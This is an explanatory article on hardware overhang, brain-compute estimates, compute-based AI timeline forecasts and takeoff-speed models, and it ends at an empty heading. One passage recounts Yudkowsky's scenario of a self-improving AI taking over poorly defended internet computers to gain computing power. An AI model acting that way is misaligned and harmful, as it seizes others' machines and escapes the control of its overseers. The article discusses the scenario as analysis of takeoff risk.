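# Hardware overhang and cheap parallel computing: can buying many machines bring powerful AI sooner?

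## What is a hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software for one. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short entry by a group that researches the future of AI, defines the term this way. If the owners of that hardware turn it over to AI, there will probably be a great many powerful systems as soon as there is one.

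AI Impacts also describes the alternative, in which the software is developed while the hardware to run it is still expensive. The first powerful AI would then cost a great deal to run, and such systems would stay rare until hardware prices fell.

*Why we need friendly AI* (2014), published in the philosophy journal *Think*, describes how a surplus of computing power could build up. In its scenario, computing power keeps doubling under Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper and denser chips, while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". By the time somebody finds them, cheap computers are plentiful, and digital minds copied across those computers soon outnumber people.

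The idea matters most to arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days), according to the online reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*. Spare hardware makes the faster ones more likely, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines.

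Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave an extreme version of this in *Hard takeoff* (2008). He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors, whose planned improvements to itself would take fifty years. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents a bigger cluster. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, fifty years would shrink to five. Yudkowsky also described an overhang of speed, which he considered subtler. A processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so the right software on a modest cluster might think much faster than a person. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the brain gets its power from billions of slow units working at once.

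*Superintelligence 6* records an obvious objection to this argument, which is that if hardware is cheap and helps, developers would already have been using a lot of it. A project that had used every machine it could afford on the way to human-level AI could add few more once it got there. One possible reply is that the right algorithm does nothing useful until it is complete, so extra machines would not have helped earlier. But this assumes a sudden jump in the software, which would itself need explaining.

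### Other uses of the word

People use "overhang" to mean different things. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post, reports that the author's friends gave different definitions when asked. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post rejects this as useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good algorithms, so the definition means nothing unless it specifies how good the algorithms are.

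A second meaning centers on this dependence on algorithms. A reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong defines a "computing overhang" as a situation where new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example is a benchmark problem in production planning, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. A calculation that would have taken 82 years in 1988 would have taken about a minute in 2003, or about 17 hours using the new algorithms on the old machine.

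Chess is a similar example. In 1997, beating the world champion Garry Kasparov required a supercomputer, Deep Blue. According to hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on an ordinary PC processor from 1994. In both cases, the hardware existed years before anyone knew how to get the better result from it. Both are also narrow problems with a clear measure of success, and neither shows how large the overhang would be for general intelligence.

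Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, used a variant of the term to describe a situation in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but nobody has realised it. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, such as a system that could do most paid work more cheaply than people. Jones worried that companies had just learned from the language model GPT-3 what they could already build, and expected projects a hundred times larger within months.

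The third meaning comes from policy debates. If a government banned progress in AI for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train much larger systems on the day the ban ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* uses "overhang" for the gap between what AI can do after a pause and what it would have done without one. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* generalises the term to any situation where leading companies could quickly scale up their training if they wanted to and the law allowed it.

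The confusion makes some company statements hard to interpret. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that short timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". He could have meant spare machines or room for better algorithms. A commenter on the "taboo" post guessed that he meant the second. From here on, "hardware overhang" means spare hardware at the time the software arrives.

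### Counting computation

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, and a computer runs a neural network as a very long series of multiplications and additions on decimal numbers. Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP/s is the number it does each second. Multiplying a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers by a list of 1,000 takes a million multiplications and almost a million additions, or about two million FLOP, whichever machine does it. AI researchers measure work in FLOP because the total depends mainly on the model and the data, so they can compare systems built years apart on different chips. Dividing the total by a machine's speed also gives a rough running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses the limits that the European Union's AI Act sets in FLOP.

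A commodity machine is a computer or chip sold in volume to ordinary buyers, such as a laptop. A laptop costing under $1,000 may do trillions of calculations a second, according to Rosenbauer's *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological Stagnation* (2026). That is on the order of 10^12 FLOP/s. For larger fleets, analysts often use a larger unit, the H100-equivalent. It is named after Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that does about 10^15 FLOP/s in the arithmetic most common in AI. A chip with half that computing power counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents.

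Training and inference both use these operations. Training produces a model, and inference runs it afterwards, for instance to answer a question. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, based on the figure in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards*. A laptop doing 10^12 FLOP/s would need about three million years for that. Inference takes far less computation. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that OpenAI trained its model GPT-4 on about 10,000 GPUs (graphics chips, which suit neural networks well) but could run it on about eight. If so, the training cluster alone could have run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. Some writers have called this mismatch an "overhang", though AI Impacts considers that use less common in recent years.

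### Ten thousand cheap machines

Suppose a powerful model needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run at a useful speed, and a $2,000 machine delivers 10^14 FLOP/s. Twenty million dollars buys 10,000 machines, which together deliver 10^18 FLOP/s. That is enough to run 1,000 copies of the model, at $20,000 each.

The division is correct, but it assumes that ten machines can do the work of one machine that is ten times as fast. No single machine in the fleet can run the model at full speed, so each copy is one job split across ten machines, which must exchange results as they go. Weather forecasting has the same requirement, because the air over one region depends at every time step on the air next to it. Running separate copies is much easier. Once one group of ten works, the buyer can set up 999 more, because the groups don't have to exchange data.

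How well ten machines work as one depends largely on the links between them. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, and bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries each second. A van full of hard drives has high bandwidth but also high latency. Suppose the ten machines must exchange results a hundred times for every word the model writes. Over a home internet connection with a delay of 50 milliseconds, the delays add up to five seconds a word. Inside one building, with a delay of ten microseconds, they add up to a thousandth of a second. *We wouldn't build a GPU today*, an essay on chip design, cites a finding that each model has an optimal cluster size, beyond which communication takes up most of the effort and adding machines can reduce performance.

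Memory matters too, since a machine that cannot hold the whole model cannot run it alone at any speed. The same 10^18 FLOP/s can therefore yield very different results:

| Condition | Copies running | Speed of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten machines work as one, with no loss | 1,000 | full |
| Groups lose half their computing power to communication | 500 | full |
| Splitting fails, but the model fits in one machine's memory | 10,000 | one tenth |
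| Splitting fails, and the model does not fit | 0 | none |

A count in H100-equivalents would not show the difference. The fleet comes to about 1,000 H100-equivalents in every row, and so would 1,000 actual H100s, even though each of those could do one copy's arithmetic without splitting it.

Some work is hard to divide among machines, however good the links between them, because each step depends on the one before. This is called serial work. When a language model writes a text, for example, each word depends on the words before it. A thousand copies can write a thousand essays at once, but they cannot finish one essay in a thousandth of the time. Training has a similar limit. At each step, the chips process a batch of data and then adjust the model. More chips can handle a larger batch, so the model needs fewer steps, but only up to the critical batch size. If that size is a million words,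 adding chips to raise the batch to ten million saves few further steps.

### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in hand, the case for expecting many powerful AIs soon after the first one runs as follows:

1. Hardware is cheap. When the software arrives, enough computing power to run it many times over exists at a price that somebody can pay.
2. Machines add up. A large number of affordable machines supplies a correspondingly large amount of useful computation.
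3. The software will run on them. The machines have the memory, the links and the type of chip that the new program needs.
4. Many copies are worth more than one.

These premises concern what happens once the software exists, not when it will exist. To conclude that buying machines brings powerful AI sooner, one must also assume that hardware helps produce the software, through larger training runs or more experiments. Sandberg (2010) observed in *Why early singularities are softer* that critics usually attack this assumption.

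The first premise looked safest a few years ago. Newman (2026) writes in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown a thousandfold, and demand has caught up. Albergotti (2026) reports in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that leading AI companies said in April 2026 they feared they had bought too little computing capacity. Such a shortage does not rule out an overhang, because the AI Impacts definition requires only that owners can divert their hardware, and chips running an old model can be switched to a better one. But a newcomer with twenty million dollars has to outbid the existing users.

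The second premise depends almost entirely on whether each copy fits on one machine or a closely linked group. The third is easy to overlook, but it may not hold. In chess, hippke found that neural-network programs adapt less well to slow hardware than classical ones do, and most AI now consists of neural networks. A program with a quite new design might also run poorly on chips built for today's models.

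The fourth premise is hardly in doubt in its weakest form, since a second copy can at least take on a second task. The dispute is over how much a thousand copies add when they all work on the same problem. Economists and forecasters often model the speed of research as proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers, human or AI, and λ is below 1. Research therefore speeds up less than in proportion to N, and this shortfall is called the parallelisation penalty. With λ at 0.5, a thousand copies work about 32 times as fast as one; with λ at 0.8, about 250 times. Yudkowsky doubted that numbers could replace quality at all. He pointed out that four chimpanzees have roughly the brain volume of one human but together can't match one human's intelligence. He also thought that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are no match for a single mind that has read every paper in the field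 and can connect their contents directly.

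## How were hardware prices used to date human-level AI?

From the 1990s on, several forecasters tried to date human-level AI by working out when a computer as powerful as the brain would become affordable. They assumed that the software would follow fairly soon after the hardware. Their calculations differ in detail but share five steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer needs to match a human brain.
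2. Find how many operations a second a dollar buys today.
3. Estimate how fast that number grows each year.
4. Choose a budget, the most that somebody would pay for a machine that can replace a person.
5. Work out how many years must pass before the budget buys the machine.

The estimated wait for human-level AI is log(H/C) / log(R) years, where H is the FLOP/s per dollar needed to match a brain within the budget, C is the FLOP/s that a dollar buys now, and R is the yearly growth factor in FLOP/s per dollar. If a brain needs 10^16 FLOP/s, the budget is $1 million, and a dollar buys 10^9 FLOP/s, then FLOP/s per dollar must grow tenfold, which takes about seven years at 40% a year. A tenfold error in the brain estimate or the budget shifts the date by about seven years, while an error in the growth rate scales the whole wait.

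### How much does a brain compute?

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. He calculated that the retina detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

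Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is loose because nobody had measured that fraction. The estimate assumes very efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons at a time. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Moravec considered too few to simulate a neuron individually.

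In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom based his estimate on the brain's connections instead. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10^17 operations a second. He took this as the upper end of the range and Moravec's 10^14 as the lower end. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the figure at 10^16.

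Anders Sandberg and Bostrom produced much larger numbers in 2008 because they estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, that is, to copy its workings in software. Simulating neurons as simple units that fire would take 10^18 FLOP/s. Adding the electrical behaviour of each cell raised this to 10^22, and adding its chemistry raised it to 10^25. The published estimates therefore differ by a factor of a hundred billion, mostly because some are for matching the brain's abilities and others are for reproducing how it works.

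### How much would anyone pay?

The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within a decade. But he didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and physicists needed them for calculations that nothing else could do. He thought nobody would use one to replace a single person when people were plentiful and cheap to hire. He expected human-level AI only once a machine with the brain's computing power cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s.

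In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec wrote that AI researchers had worked for decades with about 1 MIPS of computing power because their budgets fell as fast as computer prices. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. They got more computing power from cheaper hardware only once their budgets had little further to fall.

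But the argument about supercomputers overlooks that if a twenty-million-dollar machine produces a working program, its owner can copy the program. Elsewhere in the essay, Moravec himself described big factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would do the training and then pass the results to any number of robots. He didn't apply this point to the budget, where it would have justified spending far more than $1,000.

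Bostrom measured hardware progress by the world's fastest supercomputer, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second in December 1997. If that speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, it would reach the lower estimate of the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008 and the upper estimate between 2015 and 2024, though AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access. He also argued that brain-like computation is highly parallel, so many moderately fast processors would be enough if they were connected. In a postscript from 2000, he proposed measuring progress by how much computing power a fixed sum, such as $100 million, could buy, because the next big machines would gain their speed mainly from having more processors. A forecast based on this measure assumes that the computing power of many machines can be combined.

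Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a budget of $1 million and found that the date depended heavily on which prices they extrapolated. They estimated that brain emulation would become affordable between 2019 and 2044 based on supercomputer trends, depending on the level of detail, and between 2042 and 2087 based on trends in ordinary computers.

Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, estimated the hourly cost of computing equivalent to a human brain. One FLOP/s for an hour cost about $10^-13. She converted Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which would cost $3 an hour. Kurzweil's estimate came to $1,000 an hour, and the three brain emulations came to $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, Kurzweil's figure would drop to $100 an hour, about what a well-paid person earns, in about 2019. The emulations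 would reach that price between 2027 and 2055.

Grace also thought Moravec's budget was far too low. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about $0.16 an hour, hundreds of times less than the work is worth. She expected somebody to build an AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million, which made Moravec's date a little over a decade earlier.

### The AI Impacts calculation, then and now

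AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) measures the brain's communication performance in TEPS (traversed edges per second). This benchmark tests how fast a computer can follow links through a large network, much as signals pass from neuron to neuron. Converting the brain's TEPS into arithmetic speed gave 1 × 10^16 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. But the conversion loses most of the information that a communication benchmark adds, because two clusters with the same FLOP/s can differ widely in TEPS.

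To set a budget, AI Impacts valued a person's time at very roughly $100 an hour. Hardware often lasts about three years, or 26,280 hours, so a machine that replaces a person around the clock is worth about $2.6 million. (At 40 hours a week, it would be worth about $620,000.) Dividing the estimates of the brain's computing speed by $2.6 million shows that hardware would need to deliver between 4 × 10^9 and 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar.

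In 2017 a dollar bought between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Estimates of the hardware needed for human-level AI ranged from seven times worse than what was available to about 430 times better. Recent prices implied that computing power per dollar was growing by as little as 16% a year, which would put the arrival of human-level hardware between 2003 and 2058. At the faster long-run rate of 78% a year, the later date moves to about 2027. AI Impacts estimated a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later.

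In 2026, matching a brain would take between 10 and 340 H100-equivalents, at 10^15 FLOP/s each. The $2.6 million budget would cover them if each cost at most $260,000 on the low brain estimate, or $7,700 on the high one. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, including a share of the server, the budget buys 105. Together they perform about 10^17 FLOP/s, which is ten times the low estimate and a third of the high one. At 16% growth a year, the formula then gives a date between 16 years ago and 8 years from now. This range is somewhat optimistic, because 10^15 FLOP/s applies only to the low-precision arithmetic common in AI and the price leaves out electricity.

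At the same assumed price, $1,000 buys 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, slightly more than Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, using Grace's conversion. His forecast for the 2020s therefore looks right. Hardware for the simplest of the three emulations would cost $25 million, and hardware for the most detailed would cost $250 trillion.

### Hardware without software

The main objection to all these forecasts is that a computer as powerful as a brain won't produce human-level AI until somebody knows what software to run on it. In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate for the brain within the years Bostrom had predicted. But he also noted that general AI seemed to have had no dramatic breakthrough.

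Grace described two extreme possibilities. The brain might use simple algorithms, in which case AI would appear soon after the hardware did. Or it might depend on algorithms so good that no affordable amount of hardware could make up for not knowing them. Her own prices counted against the first possibility. If hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain really cost $3 an hour and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". But this inference depends on Moravec's estimate. Anyone who believed the brain performed 10^25 FLOP/s could reply that matching hardware was still too expensive to test the idea.

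Bostrom had tried to estimate separately when the software would be ready. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until 2012, to learn enough about how the brain learns. By 2008 he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. His later essay *When Machines Outsmart Humans* concedes that the software problem is harder to analyse rigorously than the growth of hardware.

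The usual reply is that cheap hardware helps people find the software, because it lets them run more and larger experiments. Moravec pointed to programs that could pick out objects in a cluttered scene, which took about an hour at 10 MIPS but would take a few seconds at 10,000 MIPS. Programs that read printed text relied on rules written by programmers at 10 MIPS, but past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, adds that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern neural networks decades before there was enough computing power to make them competitive.

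These cases show that some software advances depended on better hardware. They don't show how many experiments a human-level system would take, so the reply alone doesn't give a date for one. If the software still arrives after the hardware, the result is a hardware overhang, which Carl Shulman and Sandberg thought could make powerful AI arrive suddenly.

### From running a brain to training one

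Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, found a way to estimate the cost of developing the software. If developers produce it by training a very large neural network, much of that cost is computation. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI (TAI) model, whereas earlier forecasters had estimated when somebody could afford to run one.

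She began with the running cost. Her central estimate was 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second. That is ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for the less sophisticated designs of 2020. She then calculated the training cost as

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

Here F is the computation per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K·P^α is the number of learning examples the model needs, with K and α taken from evidence on how data requirements grow with model size. H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. This might be minutes or less for a customer service call, or years for skills whose benefits appear slowly. Cotra named H as her biggest source of uncertainty.

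With short horizons, her central figure for the training run was about 10^32 FLOP. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, that is more than 300 million years of experience. A cluster that could finish this run in one year could then run about 300 million copies of the trained model at human speed.

Cotra didn't rely on this formula alone. She weighed six hypotheses, or anchors, about what the brain's development has in common with training:

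| Anchor | Idea | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
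| Long horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within about 30 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. All the figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

The rest of the method resembles the older forecasts. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Her budget was far larger than Moravec's or Grace's. She assumed that spending on a single training run would eventually reach 1% of the largest economy's GDP, which would have been more than $200 billion for the United States in 2020. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, and rounded the median to 2050. In *Draft report on AI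 timelines*, the post that released the work, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

Two years later Cotra moved her median to 2040, and even that now looks late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, traces most of the error to algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute (computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. Her forecast of spending and chip prices was close, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed.

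Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a goal that nobody has reached. Later work found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image recogniser had become easy. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a successor of Cotra's model, it gave a date of 2030.

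A rough calculation supports him. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the 10^26 FLOP used in the largest training runs of 2025 would be equal to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in Cotra's units, close to her lifetime anchor. If that amount grew 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach her short-horizon figure in about 2029 and her medium-horizon figure in about 2031.

Critics also attacked the anchors. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objects that Cotra compared AI with the brain partly using cases such as dialysis machines against kidneys and solar panels against leaves, which have little to do with the state of algorithms in 2020. Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such shift had occurred by early 2026, although his belief that 2050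 was too late has held up well.

### How the dates compare with events

| Forecast | Computation needed | Budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions/s | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 operations/s | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2024 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s | $1 million | 2019 to 2087 |
| Grace, 2015 | 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s | $100 an hour | 2009 to 2055 |
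| AI Impacts, 2017 | 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s | $2.6 million | 2003 to 2058 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP for training | up to 1% of GDP | median 2052 |

Every row except the last gives a date for hardware that could run a brain, and several of the ranges are so wide that almost any outcome would fit. Moravec made the most precise prediction. If human-level AI arrives before 2030, he will have predicted the right decade thirty years in advance. But he expected AI to arrive once machines were cheap, and companies instead spent enormous sums on clusters. His $1,000 machine, at 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, would take about 80,000 years to complete one of the largest training runs of 2025.

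### What forecasts rest on now

Forecasters can now measure capable AI systems, so they depend less on comparisons with the brain. One common measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the best model in January 2026 had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and that she expected 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66, and she considered her forecast much too conservative.

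The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, built a forecasting model that used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute would produce an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Like Moravec, the group derived a date from a required amount of computation and a rate of growth, but it set the requirement differently. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become dissatisfied with time horizons because nobody knows which one corresponds to full automation. They added company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers as indicators.

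The forecasts changed much more in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

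They now think that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several simple extrapolations support the 2027 date. Extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

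These results agree better than the old brain estimates did, but they aren't independent. METR's estimate was the biggest single influence on them, and it concerns one company and has a wide range. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff reports may exaggerate, and they warned that their own quickly published work might contain modelling errors. Their earlier forecasts tended to expect progress too soon. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By contrast, the 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that other forecasters have shortened their timelines since METR's report, but many sceptics remain.

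## Would late software make the arrival of powerful AI sudden?

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) questioned the assumption behind most of these forecasts, that software soon follows hardware. In the version they examined, software lagged hardware by at most two decades, which put human-level AI before 2060. They concluded that if the software took much longer, AI would arrive later and more abruptly.

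Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, gives their reasons for taking late software seriously. Computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, yet machine intelligence had improved far less. Better hardware had helped in chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often seemed to help more. Sandberg suspected that progress in AI depended on rare insights, which adding researchers does little to speed up.

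The argument compares two cases. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI appears as soon as a leading project can afford a machine big enough to run it. That project has little computing power left for more copies, so growth has to wait for more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving for years after it is good enough to run human-level AI. Whoever then completes the software can run many copies at once.

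Suppose that in 2030 a project's budget buys just enough hardware for one human-level AI, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. If the software is ready in 2030, the project can run one copy that year and sixteen by 2040. If the software isn't ready until 2055, the same budget pays for about a thousand copies on the first day.

Sandberg concluded that people who expect the software soon should expect a gradual takeoff, while those who expect it late should expect a sharp one. He found it hard to make a coherent case for a takeoff that was both late and smooth. He also considered a late takeoff more dangerous, because after decades of disappointment few institutions would have prepared for a breakthrough, and the leading projects would have strong reasons to skimp on safety. He discussed speeding up brain emulation as one remedy, so that it would arrive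 while hardware was still scarce. But if neuroscience were the slow part, emulation would produce the same overhang.

### Weak points in the argument

The claim that the first human-level AI will use up its makers' hardware applies to a program that needs about as much computing power to run as to develop. But the developers of a neural network can run many copies on the machines that trained it, however early it is developed. A project's budget can also jump once it has something to show investors. The project can then outbid other users for existing chips instead of waiting for better ones.

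Growth at the pace of hardware need not be slow, either. Sandberg had Moore's law in mind, a doubling about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, updated in November 2026, reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a single year and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can do all the research that improves AI, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of machines. If so, an early AI could cause an abrupt takeoff without any overhang.

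Late software would make the arrival of powerful AI sudden only if the software did little until it was nearly complete. Otherwise, developers would already have put the spare machines to work. Those machines must also be able to run the new program. hippke points out that older 32-bit processors can use at most 4 gigabytes of memory, so they cannot run larger models. A future AI might similarly need chips that few people own yet, and the overhang would then be small until factories had made enough of them. Even a thousand copies of the AI would bring a sharp takeoff only if they could divide the research among themselves.

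### Later versions of the argument

Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, applied the argument to speed, as Yudkowsky had in 2008. If software is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI may think far faster than a person does, using the hardware available by then. This requires faster machines or an efficient way to split one copy across several. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser returned to the idea in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), alongside other advantages of software over brains, such as easy copying and editing.

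Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) included the overhang in a general account of takeoff speed. In that account, an AI's rate of improvement equals the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because the next improvement costs only money. Bostrom added that text already on the internet could have a similar effect on an AI that had just learned to read with understanding.

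Tom Davidson put numbers on takeoff in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the change and could make it within a year. Davidson extended Cotra's model and measured progress in effective compute:

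effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. Anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him. The length of the takeoff is roughly the time that developers take to cross this gap. If AI does none of the work, effective compute grows about threefold a year on average, and crossing the gap takes eight years. Davidson then refined the estimate in stages:

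| What the estimate includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI automates part of the work | 5 years |
| Uncertainty about the inputs | 4 years (median) |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years (median) |

The time was less than about ten months in a tenth of his simulations and more than twelve years in another tenth. The model's median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gave with the same training requirements. Two reasons for the earlier date were larger budgets and help from AI itself.

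Davidson's model contradicts the 2010 conclusion, because in it AI that is easier to develop leads to a faster takeoff. If AI is easy to develop, the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins. A developer that uses one chip in a thousand can increase its computing power a hundredfold by acquiring one in ten, before any new factory opens. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated about a 25% chance of a takeoff lasting under a year, assuming a median training requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. With a median of 10^31 FLOP, the estimate rose to about 40%.

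He found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming that powerful AI requires at least 10^38 FLOP. AI that difficult to build would probably arrive late, and it would arrive gradually, a combination Sandberg had found hard to defend.

The two arguments differ because they treat software differently. Shulman and Sandberg imagined a missing insight that no amount of hardware could replace. Davidson assumed that enough hardware could make up for weaker algorithms, so his model has no period when the hardware is sufficient but an idea is missing. He didn't test that assumption, and he left out shortages of data and delays in putting AI to work. If human-level AI needs an idea that larger training runs cannot replace, Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 argument still applies.

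Davidson guessed that AI would be speeding up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8 by the time it could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated the actual speedup at 1.7, which is within that range.

### How much can better algorithms get out of old machines?

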